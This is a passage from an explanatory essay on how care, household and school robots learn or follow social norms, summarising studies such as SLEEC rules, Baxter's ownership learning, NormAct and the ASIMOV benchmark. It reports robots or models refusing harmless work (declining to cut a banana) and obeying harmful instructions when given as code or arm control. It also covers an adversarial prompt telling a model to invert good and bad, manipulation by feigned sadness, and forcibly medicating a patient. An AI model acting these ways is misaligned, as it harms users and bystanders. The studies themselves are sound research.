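They also report an earlier proof that a sum of fixed weights can't capture how duties interact. If that holds when someone refuses medicine, it counts against planners that add up penalties, like the one Malle and colleagues proposed for the ward.

### The scores behind one reminder

The later eldercare robot uses a principle to choose among six actions. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives each action's scores on seven duties at one moment. The table omits three of the duties (to minimise harm, to minimise non-interaction and to prevent immobility) because every action scores zero on them.

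| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. A reminder scores 2 points higher than charging on commitments and 2 points lower on readiness, and the two actions are otherwise equal, so the principle must give priority to the commitment here. Notifying an overseer reduces autonomy the most, by one point more than a warning, and scores better than a reminder only on readiness. The robot presumably chooses this only after it perceives something that changes the scores, such as a refusal or an ignored warning.

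The principle comes from cases, but someone also has to decide how events change the numbers. In this table, a reminder does not reduce the patient's autonomy, which seems right for the first reminder of an evening but wrong for the sixth. This robot also learns nothing from the patient. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) argues that the principles should come from a consensus of ethicists, on the grounds that people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

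### Five ethicists and 28 dilemmas

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about medication reminding, treatment reconsideration, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%, and in every dilemma most of the ethicists chose the same answer as the program.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions were training cases, for which the program had already received a verdict. The 88% is therefore a generous estimate of how well the program would do on new cases.

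The ethicists disagreed most about treatment reconsideration, where a health worker either tries again to change a patient's mind or accepts the decision as final. A robot faces a very similar choice when someone refuses a pill. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to use machines in such a sensitive area, and that machines shouldn't make decisions that ethicists disagree about. But a robot that reminds people to take medicine will get refusals, and it will then have to decide whether to repeat the reminder or drop it.

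No patients, carers or relatives took part in the test. The learned norms come from a small group of ethicists that doesn't include the woman in the flat.

### Writing the rules down with the people concerned

She would have more of a say under a second approach, in which a group writes down the norms before the robot is used. The group can include ethicists, lawyers, regulators, developers and users. Their rules are called SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a prototype robot from the ALMI project. The robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and it can call for help if the person falls. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer centre in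 Barcelona helped to define these tasks.

The group starts from a principle such as autonomy and replaces it with something the robot can check, such as whether the person assents. Each rule has a trigger and a response, often with a time limit, and may have exceptions that begin with "unless". One ALMI rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person doesn't assent, the robot must not call for four minutes.

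Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose she falls at 7:00 and refuses help, and the alarm goes off at 7:01. The fire rule requires a call by 7:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 7:04. A software tool finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a formal language with a clock and searching for pairs that no robot could always obey together. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. That removes the conflict, but the robot then has to respect her refusal for only a minute. An exception for fire would have made it respect her refusal for longer when there was no fire.

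A second tool checks the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose. It showed that the rules would never let the robot call for help when someone was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't assent. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot can check whether she is responsive by asking if she is okay. This corrects a potentially fatal mistake, but the rule would still forbid the call if a woman with concussion or dementia said she was fine and didn't want help, as she may well do without understanding that she is hurt.

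Refusals also create conflicts for other SLEEC rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict that arises when a user asks for privacy and asks the system to stop monitoring her vital signs, while the assessed risk is high and she hasn't consented to escalation.

Exceptions can also have exceptions. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed. It then leaves them closed and tells her why, but if she is highly distressed, it opens them anyway. In earlier translations into logic, "unless" became "or", which leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions, so the revised form nests the exceptions in a fixed order. Logic can't determine how upset she must be to count as "highly distressed", though,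 and the robot would have to judge from her face and voice whether she is.

### What learning and writing each leave out

A learned principle gives an answer in cases nobody discussed, but it can only use features that someone has scored. If no case mentioned that a pill makes the patient nauseous, the program will treat her refusal like anyone else's. Patients and carers can object to a written rule before the robot acts on it, but written rules cover only the situations the group foresaw. The checking tools find contradictions among the rules, but they find dangerous gaps only if someone has listed the danger. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into standard logic, still calls for an ethical review of the whole system.

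Neither method deals well with differences between people. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) cite evidence that ethical requirements vary subtly even within one region, so they built a simulated eldercare robot with an adjustable moral character. Two sisters in the same care home may differ just as much, if one is grateful for three reminders and the other feels insulted by the first. Calinescu and colleagues say that letting a robot update its rules for a particular user, while keeping the guarantees from the original checks, is an open problem.

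A robot could combine the two approaches. Written rules could specify when it must call for help and forbid it from ever using force, while the robot could learn how often to remind the person in its care and in what tone.

### How people judge a robot that overrides a refusal

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) report some of the views that the ethicist test left out. They interviewed 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient. Most reacted with aversion or fear. The patient's loss of autonomy disturbed them, and many became so absorbed in it that they forgot the story involved a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse because she would know what she was doing, but many others said that one could at least ask her for her reasons.

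Four experiments used similar stories set in 2035. A doctor orders a nurse to make sure a patient takes his medicine, but the patient refuses. The nurse, human or robot, either medicates him by force or disobeys the doctor. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items.

In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library rated forced medication by the robot 0.97 points lower than the same act by the human. When the nurse respected the refusal, they rated robot and human equally. The later experiments tested other explanations. With 981 people online, the gap for forced medication was 0.58 points when the story described the nurse as competent and 0.68 when it said incompetent. With 267 library visitors, the gap was 0.56 if the patient was alive the next day and 0.70 if he had died suddenly. In the last experiment, with 500 people online, an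 AI doctor gave the order in half of the stories. The gap was 1.44 points, and participants liked the robot's disobedience best when the order came from the AI doctor.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer a robot that can disobey an order out of respect for autonomy. Their story makes that preference fairly easy to hold, because it mentions that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. Participants might have judged differently if the patient needed insulin. The experiments also compared force with doing nothing, while a real care robot would mostly choose between another reminder and a phone call. In earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, people's judgments depended on whether the robot repeated its request or used force, and on how ill the patient was.

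### Dementia, and a carer's habits

All of this assumes that the person refusing is able to make that decision. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, mild cognitive impairment affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over, and robots could help them in ways that include medication reminders. Many of them can decide for themselves whether to take a pill. Some will later lose that ability, often unevenly, so that a person may understand the choice at breakfast but not at bedtime. Calinescu and colleagues write that consent needs renewing only over days or weeks, which seems too slow for someone whose understanding changes within a day.

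When patients can no longer express their will, designated decision-makers decide for them. According to ATrain Education's *Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, a course for care staff, these decision-makers should put aside their own wishes and do what they believe the patient would have done. A robot would need to know who a patient's decision-maker is and which decisions that person can make. It would also help if the patient had recorded her wishes while she could, for example that she wants the robot to ask twice and then leave her alone.

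A robot that learns on site may also learn a carer's paternalism. Suppose a daughter praises it whenever her mother's pillbox is empty and scolds it whenever a pill is left. The feedback is sincere and consistent, and it teaches the robot to treat a refusal as an obstacle. A robot that learned from the mother's scowls instead might stop reminding her at all. Her acceptance isn't a safe guide either, because a robot could mistake resignation for consent. In the Finnish interviews, some of the residents who needed the most care objected less to forced medication because they supposed they would get used to anything.

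One remedy is to limit what a carer may teach the robot. A daughter could teach it when her mother is usually awake, but written rules that her praise could not change would set the number of reminders and when to call for help. The care provider could also test for paternalism with pairs of simulated refusals that differ in one respect, such as the importance of the medicine or whether the patient understands the choice. If the robot presses equally hard in both cases, it has learned to ignore a difference that matters. The provider would have to repeat the test every few months and have both residents and professionals judge the robot's responses.

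### Affection as a means of persuasion

A robot can also persuade someone to take a pill by looking sad. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that social robots are deceptive by design, since a smile suggests friendliness the robot doesn't have. They cite a robot that persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them its "secrets", and another that used a script that drew on people's cultural background to get them to help it for nearly 30% longer. Telling users how such a robot works may not protect them, because they respond to it by instinct, and people who soon forget the explanation have even less protection.

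Norm learning could make this worse. If a robot gets a reward for each dose taken, and a disappointed face works better than a plain reminder, reinforcement learning will favour the disappointed face even if no designer intended it. This seems to be another behaviour to prohibit in writing.

Some products already serve as companions. Berlinger (2026) describes ElliQ, which looks like a desk lamp and stands next to a touch screen in the user's home. It has no face, by design, but Berlinger calls it "she" because of its voice and persona. ElliQ keeps track of medications and can notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well. It can't access the user's financial data, even if the user asks it to, so at least some of its conduct follows limits fixed in advance. SLEEC rules seem to be further from ordinary use. ALMI is a prototype, and the nine rules in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing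 Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) are for an imagined robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre.

The case for companion robots is that attachment can do people good even if it is one-sided. Berzuk and colleagues accept that such attachments may improve a person's sense of well-being, and think the risks depend on how the robot is designed and used. A lonely man who enjoys a robot's morning greeting may not be harmed by it, but the greeting is harder to defend if the robot uses his fondness to change his mind about treatment.

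### The objection from care ethics

Some philosophers think the whole approach rests on a mistaken idea of care. *Care Norms and Carebots* (Respess, 2026) draws on the care theorist Maurice Hamington, who holds that the norms of good care emerge within a particular relationship, through humble inquiry, connection and response. A good carer notices when the pill isn't really the issue and sits down to talk. A principle drawn from six cases doesn't cover that, and neither does a rule with two exceptions. Respess adds that empathy involves recognising a shared vulnerability, not just predicting the right emotion to display.

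The objection is strongest against robots that follow fixed rules. A robot that revised its norms in response to one person would come closer to what Hamington describes, and Respess doesn't rule out that robots could one day learn through such interactions. But a robot could be useful without caring about anyone. Someone who forgets her pills needs a reminder, and if she refuses an important pill, she needs a person to come and ask why. A rule can be good enough for giving the reminder and deciding to fetch that person, as long as someone is available to come. In a care home that bought the robot to save on staff, there might be no one to fetch.

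Respess thinks the norms would still have to come from the caregivers who do the work, but that they have no obligation to train their potential replacements. They might invite a robot in as an apprentice. Nurses who correct a delivery robot at least get their supplies delivered, but a home carer who teaches a robot when to repeat a reminder and when to accept a refusal may be helping it replace her.

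## Household robots: ownership, privacy and unstated house rules

Households rarely write down their rules, and people tend to state one only after somebody has broken it. A hospital, by contrast, can give a robot's designers a manual and a senior nurse to check it with. A home robot clearing a family's dining table might find a half-finished jigsaw, a guest's phone and a letter from the bank. Whether it may pack up the jigsaw, move the phone or leave the letter where the children will read it depends on the family, which has probably never discussed it.

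House rules also vary between homes. A closed bedroom door means "keep out" in one home, while in another it is closed only to keep the cat off the bed. A robot that learned from everyone present would also learn from visitors, cleaners and toddlers, none of whom agreed to teach it or to be filmed by its cameras. Most of its mistakes would require only an apology, but a few would be permanent, such as throwing out the only photograph of a grandparent.

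### Whose mug is it?

What a robot may do with an object often depends on who owns it. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system, run on a Baxter robot, that learns both who owns each object and which rules apply. The system stores norms as short logical rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which forbids throwing away anything that has an owner. It also stores permissions for single objects, because an owner may let the robot handle all his things except his favourite pencil. For each object, it estimates the probability that each person owns it. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because people can own an object jointly.

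The robot guesses owners from an object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it, on the assumption that similar objects have the same owner. It can also learn from a reprimand, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a robot's only rule is not to throw away anything that Casey or Blake owns. It gives a mug a 0.3 probability of being Casey's and, independently, a 0.2 probability of being Blake's (the numbers are invented). The probability that the rule protects the mug is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If someone stops the robot from throwing the mug away, the probability that it is Casey's rises to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68, because the rule certainly applies if Casey owns it. The probability that it is Blake's rises to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. If the mug were red and the robot also had a rule against throwing away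 red things, that rule would already explain why the robot was stopped, and neither probability would change.

The robot can also infer a general rule from what people allow or forbid in particular cases. It starts with a rule that covers everything, as GenEth did when learning from ethicists' verdicts, and narrows it until it forbids few of the actions that people have allowed. In one demonstration, Baxter had data on who owned the blocks in front of it. A person forbade it to pick up three owned blocks and allowed it to pick up an unowned one. Baxter inferred that it shouldn't pick up owned blocks, and it refused when the person asked it to pick up another owned block.

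People also state rules outright, but rarely word them precisely. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "don't touch it while I'm using it", but it hardly ever means "don't touch anybody's stuff". So when a stated rule conflicts with earlier permissions, the program narrows the rule and doesn't widen it. A reprimand that the current rules don't predict is harder to interpret, because the robot may be missing a rule or may be wrong about who owns the object. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb, in which the robot looks for a new rule if more than 10% of the permissions conflict with the current rules, and otherwise revises its beliefs about ownership.

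They tested the rule learning in a simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three norms. When the robot knew every owner and had heard a permission for every block, its rules were right 99.5% of the time. When ownership was uncertain and the robot had heard permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, this fell to 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. In that case, the learned rules often differed in meaning from the real ones, even where they gave the right answer. In another test, the robot had to throw away everything it was allowed to, and the simulation corrected each mistake, which a person would have to be present to do in a real home. The robot learned quickly, making about six mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that never learned.

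### How a second person overturns the refusal

Tan and colleagues also filmed Baxter with real people. When asked to clear its workspace, the robot reaches for a red object, and a user named Xuan tells it, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot takes this as both a ban on that object and a claim that Xuan owns it. It then correctly predicts that the other red objects are also Xuan's and leaves them alone. Colour would be a less reliable guide in a family with matching mugs. A second user, Jake, tells the robot to throw away Xuan's object, and it refuses and apologises. Jake then claims that the object is his alone and repeats the command, and the robot throws the object away.

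So Xuan's property is safe only until someone else claims it. The system has no way to discount a claim, and in a home the person making it might be a four-year-old or a flatmate who wants less clutter. A safer system would treat a claim as evidence and weigh it against what the action would destroy. Baxter could have put the object in a box and asked Xuan later.

The same problem affects the threshold at which the robot obeys a rule. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, it leaves the wallet alone only when the user has set the threshold below 0.75. Using the same threshold for every object makes little sense, since a 75% chance of ownership should be enough to protect a wallet but perhaps not an empty can.

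Tan and colleagues list further limits. The robot learns norms only for its own actions, so it doesn't learn what a guest may do. It has no method for settling conflicts between norms. It also can't represent borrowing, which needs a norm that expires. This matters a good deal in families, where people often lend each other things without saying for how long.

### Keeping a rule that nobody mentions

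Baxter's programmers gave it the concept of ownership, whereas a robot run by a vision-language model starts with a general knowledge of manners. It may not use that knowledge when a request doesn't mention manners. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In every scene, the model can reach its goal by following a norm or by breaking it. For example, a friend asks it to help find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The model gets a first-person view of the scene and a map that numbers the objects, and it chooses from a fixed list of actions such as asking, waiting or opening a door. Separate checks record whether it reached the goal and whether it broke the norm at any point.

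GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each went through all the scenes, for a total of 1,650 trials. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in only 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was to reach the goal but break the norm. The models followed the norm in 0.7% of trials in the bedroom task, compared with 56.0% in the task involving a host's belongings.

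Zhao and colleagues then added a hint to the same tasks. A broad hint, such as a request to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%. Stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%, and to 71.3% in the bedroom task. Even with the exact rule, the models both followed the norm and reached the goal in only 50.6% of trials.

They tried three more kinds of help, but only with Gemini 3 Pro. The first was a written description of the relevant facts, such as a visible queue, without the rule itself. The second was five norms that a search program retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms. The third came from NormPredictor, a small model they had trained to suggest which norm applied to a scene it was shown.

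| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| NormPredictor's suggestion | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description helped almost as much as the exact rule, while the retrieved norms barely helped. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model's main difficulty is identifying what matters in the scene, and that it has less trouble with general knowledge of norms. The result with the broad hint supports this inference, because the hint doubled compliance without giving any information about the scene or the rule.

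However, both comparisons have weak points. The description for the bedroom task includes an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door is open, which nearly states the rule. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have given the model nothing useful to apply.

Stating the exact rule also reduced one kind of failure but increased another. A classifier sorted the failures by cause. The share of all trials that failed because the model hadn't worked out the norm fell from 47.3% without a hint to 12.5% with the exact rule, while failures to combine the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. When the task was to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, the exact rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials with both good manners and a completed task fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. A household robot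 with the same problem could be polite but fail to finish its errands, which would make it less useful to its owner.

Some of the lowest scores may be partly due to the set-up. Without a hint, the models never washed the dishes they had used and never put the mop back. Both norms apply after the goal is reached, but an episode ended as soon as the model judged its task complete. The instructions also address the model as a person who is hungry and wants the bread on the table, or who is visiting a friend. NormAct therefore measures whether a model follows norms for human guests, and a household may expect a robot to follow different ones, such as not taking food for itself.

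### Seeing the scene and judging it

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests judgment but not action, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos. Each question lists five things the person wearing the camera could do next, several of them plausible, and the task is to choose the most appropriate one and the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping oneself safe.

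People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the models, with 53.7%, followed by o4-mini with 50.0%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the models a robot could use today would perform.

In *EGONORMIA*, Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of models' errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception. In NormAct, by contrast, descriptions of the scene helped models most, but people had already picked out the few facts relevant to the norm for those descriptions. A model can detect an open bedroom door and still fail to account for whose bedroom it is. *EGONORMIA* would count that as bad reasoning, and NormAct would count it as a failure to identify evidence.

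Retrieval also worked better here, improving a model's performance on new questions by 10% when it could look up examples from *EGONORMIA* itself. Records of similar situations may help more than general rules. If so, a household robot would benefit from storing both the rule "don't interrupt" and a record of the time it entered the study during a phone call and what happened next.

### Constitutions written from imagined accidents

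A developer can also put the norms into the model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models at Google DeepMind write robot constitutions. The process started with ordinary frames from videos of homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a change to make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it. The vision-language model then invented contexts for the picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

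This produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly the same. A merging program adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. A language model then amends the rule by inventing a case in which it would give the wrong result, rewriting it to allow for that case, and repeating the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would stop a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient in a life-saving operation. An amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

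Sermanet and colleagues scored 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which is unrelated to DARPA's military research programme of the same name. The questions come from the altered images, American hospitals' injury reports and invented dilemmas. For each question, a model decides whether an instruction is undesirable, and the score is its agreement with people's answers. The injury reports supplied only questions. The image-based constitutions took all their rules from the images, but those rules also helped with the injury questions.

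The best constitution reached 84.3% agreement, averaged over two conditions. It scored 87.7% in the normal condition and 80.9% in the adversarial one, where the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to obey its constitution. Without a constitution, the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 83.6% and 33.6%. The constitution added about 4 points in the normal condition and 47 in the adversarial one, so its main benefit was protection against tampering. The comparison favours the constitution somewhat, because the model without one was asked whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule.

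The winning constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel, so few families would read it. A two-line constitution with one amendment did slightly better in the normal condition, at 88.8%, but fell to 61.3% in the adversarial condition because it left so much to the model's own judgment. Amending a constitution doesn't always improve it. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average score of Asimov's three laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

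Nobody in the household has contributed to such a constitution. One of the generated rules tells the robot to respect other people's privacy and property, but the robot still has to find out that the bank letter is private and that the phone belongs to the guest. Baxter's system is built to find out such things, so a robot could combine a general constitution with what it has learned about ownership in the home.

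General rules can also give the wrong result in a particular home. In a live trial, a model refused to approve cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule would have kept a robot from touching door handles without an adult present, which could suit a clinic but would prevent a household robot from moving around the house on its own. Sermanet and colleagues want people to edit a constitution for each environment and don't recommend any single one.

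### From answering questions to stopping in time

The benchmark's second version tests whether models detect danger as it develops. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) bases the scenarios on injury reports, including one of a three-year-old with his grandmother's pill in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time on average. With videos of similar situations, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, but it identified the last moment when the injury could be prevented to within half a second in only 56% of the videos.

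The models did worst when they had to combine a picture with the limits of a particular robot. In a typical task, the model was told that the robot needed both arms for anything over 10 kilograms and couldn't lift more than 20, and had to point to the objects the robot could safely lift. The models broke such constraints in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Models given extra training on written reasoning about the constraints did better than all of them.

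A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Google DeepMind's robot models in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that the benchmark tests: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering a protective stop, keeping the robot's movement model away from tasks it can't do, and asking people for help when an instruction is ambiguous. The last is close to what a household needs, because a robot that asks "is this rubbish?" can avoid many mistakes. But it also has to remember the answers, because people will soon stop using a robot that asks about every sock. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, points out that the benchmark checks a model under test conditions and doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

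According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the new reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is near and lets it resume once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this behavior as part of ongoing research, not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Stopping for people is sensible with a heavy machine, but in a small kitchen with two children, the robot may stop too often to finish the dishes.

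### What a robot approves and whom it distrusts

A model that rejects a harmful request in a questionnaire may still carry it out. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, reports an experiment by Sun and colleagues on seven leading models in simulation. The models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as ordinary text requests. They refused 25% when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18 or 19% when they controlled the arm or its joints directly. The survey also reports that between 38% and 56% of successful runs in RoboCasa, a simulator for household tasks, broke at least one safety condition. A family therefore can't learn much about how a robot will act from high scores on written safety questions.

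*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, found that language models proposed for robots labelled some groups untrustworthy, including people described as mute, and accepted instructions such as taking away a person's mobility aid. Both failures could harm visitors to a home. A robot built on such a model might learn a family's norms and greet guests politely, but still follow one of them from room to room because it had labelled that guest untrustworthy. Its owners might never notice, because it would be polite to them.

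### Robots for sale and the people behind the cameras

The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described humanoids in 2026 as still far from ready for the home, despite impressive demonstrations. Companies have begun to sell them anyway. 1X opened orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, with first deliveries planned for 2026. The company said its staff would steer the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do alone.

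An operator who steers a robot has to see what is in front of it, which in a home can include unmade beds, medicine and children. 1X said that owners would approve each session, could mark areas as off limits and could have people blurred in the operator's view. The robot follows these rules as settings and doesn't learn them. The owner controls the settings, so a babysitter who doesn't want a stranger watching her can't change them, and she may not know that anyone is watching.

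Remote operation also complicates norm learning, because a robot trained on recordings of its operators learns their habits. If an operator looking for scissors opens a private drawer and is never told that it is private, the robot learns that opening drawers is acceptable. The family might have objected if they had seen a guest do the same.

Google DeepMind's software also doesn't seem to offer a way to teach house rules. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model that adapts to a new robot body with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. A family can tell such a robot what to do and presumably add "and stay out of the bedroom". NormAct suggests that stating the rule would help a lot, but someone would have to remember to do so every time unless the robot kept the rule and knew when it applied.

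### When the household disagrees

Tan and colleagues let two people own the same object if both claim it, but many household quarrels are over rules rather than who owns what. One parent may want the children's rooms tidied, the other may want them left alone, and a teenager may want the robot to keep out altogether. Averaging their answers would not settle whether the robot should enter the room.

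A majority vote is a poor way to settle a rule that protects one person. Three members of a family shouldn't be able to vote to let the robot read the fourth one's letters. It seems fairer to divide authority by what is at stake. Each person would decide about their own belongings and body, whoever uses a room would decide when the robot may enter, and the adults together would decide about shared spaces. Parents would need some power to overrule a young child, but less as the child grows up, so somebody would have to revise the arrangement.

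The person who bought the robot will usually control its account, which gives them more power than the rest of the household may want them to have. A controlling partner could teach the robot that reporting on visitors is good behaviour by rewarding it every time. Fixed rules should therefore prevent any one person from teaching the robot to watch another adult in secret. Visitors need a smaller set of rights than residents, which nobody should have to grant them. They should be able to tell the robot to leave their bag alone and to stop recording them, but not to throw out their host's things.

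### Three rounds in a simulator and three months in a flat

Zhao and colleagues say their scores don't show whether a model is ready for use. A NormAct episode lasts at most three rounds of planning. The scenes have no sensor noise or relationships that change over time, and their norms aren't culturally universal. Each scene contains one norm, chosen by the designers, with a verified way to satisfy it. In a real home, a robot may face several norms at once or none, and it would be a nuisance if it acted cautiously when no norm applied.

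A household robot that makes 20 decisions a day about other people's things and gets 99% of them right will still make about six mistakes a month. The questions in *EGONORMIA* and ASIMOV are separate from one another, so they can't show whether a robot makes a new mistake each week or repeats the same one with the same person, or whether it notices when a rule no longer applies, for instance because the guest room has become the baby's room.

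Before leaving a robot alone with a pile of clutter, a household could test it by hiding a wallet and an old photograph in the pile and seeing what it does with them. Someone could also ask it to fetch something from a room it should stay out of, first as the owner and then as a visitor. The robot could also list the norms it has learned and who taught each one, so that the family can delete any rule that a relative taught it for fun. This works with explicit rules like Baxter's, but a neural network's norms can't be listed this way, so the family could only repeat the test with different objects.

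## Schools and playrooms: robots taught by children and imitated by them

A child who teaches a robot to take turns may also learn about turn-taking from it. Young children are still working out which rules are only manners and which protect people from harm, so a robot that plays with them every day could affect what they conclude. Schools, unlike families, write down many of their rules and have teachers with recognised authority to enforce them. But pupils also have unwritten rules, such as when it is fair to tell on a classmate. These can differ between classes, and an adult who tried to teach them to a robot might get them wrong.

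### Eight-year-olds as teachers

*Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025) tested whether children can teach a robot by evaluative feedback in an ordinary classroom. Fifty-eight pupils aged eight and nine at one British primary school took part, and 53 were included in the analysis. The robot, a small humanoid called JD, played two French games. In the vocabulary game, it matched five English words for parts of the body to their French translations. In the grammar game, it sorted French words into feminine, masculine and plural. Each child taught the robot one game and practised the other alone on a tablet.

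The robot chose an answer, and the child tapped "correct" or "incorrect" on a screen. The robot then updated its estimate of how good that answer was:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · (h − Q(s, a))

Here s is the question, a is the answer, h is +1 if the child tapped "correct" and −1 if the child tapped "incorrect", and α is the learning rate. All the estimates start at zero, and the robot always gives the answer with the highest estimate. Suppose α is 0.5 (an invented value). One "correct" raises an answer's estimate to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75. If the child then taps "incorrect" by mistake, the estimate drops to −0.125, below the zero of any untried answer. One mistaken tap can therefore outweigh two correct ones, though further lessons would correct the estimate.

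The children judged the robot's answers correctly 89% of the time in the vocabulary game and 74% of the time in the grammar game. Two weeks later, those who had taught the robot vocabulary scored on average 0.9 points higher than before the session, while those who had practised alone scored 1.7 points lower. The two groups' vocabulary scores hadn't differed significantly right after the session, and their grammar scores didn't at either time. Children who started with low scores gained most from teaching, although they had the most room to improve.

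It isn't clear how much of the vocabulary result came from teaching. The robot also pointed to the body part it was naming, which the children with only a tablet didn't see. A comparison with a robot that pointed but needed no teaching would have separated the two effects.

The pupils taught JD French, not norms, so the study shows only that children of this age can give this kind of feedback. A child who was unsure could look up the right answer in a help panel, but no panel could settle whether a robot should report a pupil who copied someone's homework. If about a quarter of judgments were wrong in a grammar exercise with the answers available, children teaching a robot norms can be expected to make many mistakes too. JD also started from zero with each child. A robot that kept its lessons would pass one child's idea of fairness on to the next, and the most talkative pupils would have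 the most influence, as the most talkative people would on a hospital ward.

Teaching a robot a norm may still benefit the child, because deciding whether the robot pushed in requires thinking about what counts as pushing in. Nobody seems to have tested whether children understand a norm better after teaching it to a robot, but Tarakli's method could be adapted to test this.

### Going along with the robots

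In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) studied influence in the other direction, using a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A participant sees a line and says which of three other lines has the same length. The answer is obvious, but the others in the room answer first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer.

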